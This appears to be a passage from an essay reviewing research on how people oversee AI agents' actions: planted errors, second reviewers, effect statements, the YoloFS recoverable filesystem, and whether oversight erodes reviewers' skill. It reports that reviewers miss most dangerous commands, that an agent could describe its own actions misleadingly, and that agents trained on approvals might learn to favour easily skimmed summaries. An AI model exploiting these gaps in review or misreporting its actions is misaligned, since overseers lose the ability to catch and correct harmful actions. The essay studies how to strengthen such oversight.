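Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was artificial, and airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their eye-tracking experiment, 32 students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. The researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 real displays and pointed out each planted target after the student answered. Detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

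The benefit depended on how much a target resembled the planted ones. In a related experiment, detection didn't improve for a letter that the researchers never planted, and it improved most for a letter that they planted every time. Eye tracking suggests this happened because students looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen planted most, without examining more letters in total. A company that planted mistyped refunds might get clerks to check amounts more closely, but not to notice more often when an email names the wrong customer.

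At the experiment's ratio of one planted case to three real ones, 80 real refund prompts would need about 27 fake ones. The fakes also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the projection system less effective.

Planted errors also let a company measure its detection rate, though small samples give only a rough figure. If a clerk catches eight of 16 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Anthropic's vendor used a planted command with its testers, but only to measure detection. It is unknown whether planting errors regularly would make people who approve agents' actions more careful.

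### Adding a second reviewer

Two independent reviewers who each stop 45% of harmful actions would together stop about 70% (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70), because a harmful action has to get past both. If each also stops 8.3% of acceptable actions, together they would stop about 16% of those.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Anthropic's tester study allows a rough check, with auto mode as one reviewer and the testers as the other. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's.

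Two reviewers may also relax because each relies on the other. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews in a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the problem of missing rare targets in visual searches, and another in which it didn't.

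A company can save labor by sending only some decisions to the second reviewer. In the hospital where prescribers overrode most of the very severe alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides. They recommended a change in 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so changing one prescription took about 40 reviews. That could be worthwhile if the change prevents serious harm, but the figures don't show how many dangerous overrides the pharmacists missed. Having two people review the same agent's permission prompts seems to be another untested arrangement. If a company tries it, hiding each answer until both have decided would at least prevent one person from copying the other.

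### Showing an action's effects instead of its command

A prompt can also make the reviewer's question easier to answer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, detection was highest (75.8%) when one sentence summed up the combined effect of the agent's steps.

The sentence has to come from somewhere other than the agent, which could describe its own action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues' software records the agent's tool calls directly and keeps a history for every file. If L(z) is the set of sources behind file z, a new file z′ made from files z₁ to zₖ inherits all their histories:

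L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

If the agent builds a spreadsheet from raw invoices and then renames it, the software still treats it as invoice data. Before the agent emails the file, the software compares the file's history with the user's instructions. It can class the action as allowed, a violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

Participants in the experiment always saw correct statements. In a separate test without people, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations (89%). If reviewers caught 75.8% of the flagged violations and none of the others, their overall detection rate would be about 68%, roughly the same as the 67.5% with a plain log of the agent's actions. This assumption is pessimistic, since reviewers might catch some unflagged violations by reading the history. With incomplete records, the software recognized only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

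The researchers also let the software block actions by itself. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases, where their judgment adds the most.

### Storage that lets people inspect and undo changes

Zhong and colleagues designed a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, to make approval before each command largely unnecessary. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work but keeps its changes provisional:

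1. YoloFS puts the agent's edits, deletions and renames in separate storage. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay intact until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, and the user can still inspect what it abandoned.
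3. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a protected file. The request names the file, such as a private login key, instead of the routine build command that tried to read it. The user can turn the answer into a rule that applies whichever command tries next.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as a code formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it stopped to ask the user. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. One of these three involved a deployment script that copied the source folder and then deleted the original.

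On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests per task, because its sandbox let most commands run without a prompt.

A script answered the requests in these tests, so they show that the damage could be undone but not that a person would have noticed it. The three changes that fooled the agent looked plausible, and people often accept plausible errors in finished work. The test projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing folder would be much easier to see than in a large project. A filesystem also can't undo actions outside it, such as a payment.

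### Which remedies raise detection

| Remedy | Effect on detection | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Details and history in the prompt | Rose from 45% to 67.5% | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Rose from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong | On plans only, with no significant gain |
| Planted errors | Rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, for similar targets | Used only to measure detection |
| Varied warnings | Slowed the decline over three weeks | None found |
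| One-sentence statement of effects | Rose from 67.5% to 75.8%, possibly by chance | Yes |
| Tiering or fewer prompts | Unclear, because hard stops explain the best result | No gain in Yan's experiment |
| Second reviewer | Conflicting results | None found with two people |
| Recoverable storage | Not measured | Yes, with a script as the user |

Some popular changes have shown only benefits other than better error detection. The redesigned action record tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, seemed to make people faster and more confident but no better at finding errors. Ghosh and colleagues' combined exercises did better than the alternatives only on perceived helpfulness.

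### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts won't be enough, because using agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their premise is that people must oversee agents while the agents work, because neither advance testing nor checking the final output reliably catches costly mistakes. The laboratory agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group supports the claim that such checks can miss mistakes. But the scientists caught that error by reviewing the agent's method afterwards, so live supervision isn't always necessary if the company can still undo the result.

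The next premise is that oversight takes skill, attention and an understanding of the current situation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%. Skill clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of these cases.

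Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that extended use of agents erodes these abilities. They cite users' own reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures whether people catch errors. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists provides more direct evidence. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It also concerns doctors who did the work with AI's help, whereas Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", is about supervision. Testing that claim would require measuring the same approvers' detection rates over months.

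Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make agents worse. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, a tired reviewer rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review more careless. The authors present this as a potential feedback loop and don't identify a deployed agent that has learned to behave this way.

They conclude from these premises that developers should make approval take more effort, for example by having reviewers record their own view first or say what evidence would change their mind. They also say employers should schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, train them and have them regularly do the work without AI. The evidence for these measures is uneven. In the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at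 noticing problems that the automation failed to report. Becker and colleagues cite research in which a forced delay before answering didn't eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Rotation might restore attention, but Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

One of the three objections the paper considers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted in one way, by approving less and interrupting more, but nobody knows whether they catch more errors.

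Better tools and more transparency can help approvers, but explanations can also increase misplaced trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong answers, and Hossain and colleagues greatly improved detection by adding relevant facts to a prompt. The evidence is therefore stronger for tools that give people something to check the action against than for rotation.

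The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that regulations require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can't fix the problem if those users judge poorly. That is a fair reply about future agents, but it doesn't settle whether an automated reviewer should take over some decisions from people today. Mitchell and colleagues do recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgment.

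Friction also has drawbacks. The paper notes that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Users who dislike prompts often turn them off. Friction can also make people reject good work. Suppose it had the same effect on approvals as in the experiment with meals, raising detection by 19 percentage points and wrong stops by five. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, each harmful action lost $5,000 and each wrong stop cost $20, the extra detection would save 95 cents per action, while the extra wrong stops would cost about a dollar. The company would lose money even before paying for the reviewer's time. If one action in 100 were harmful, the same friction would save $9.50 per action, and the extra wrong stops would still cost about a dollar.
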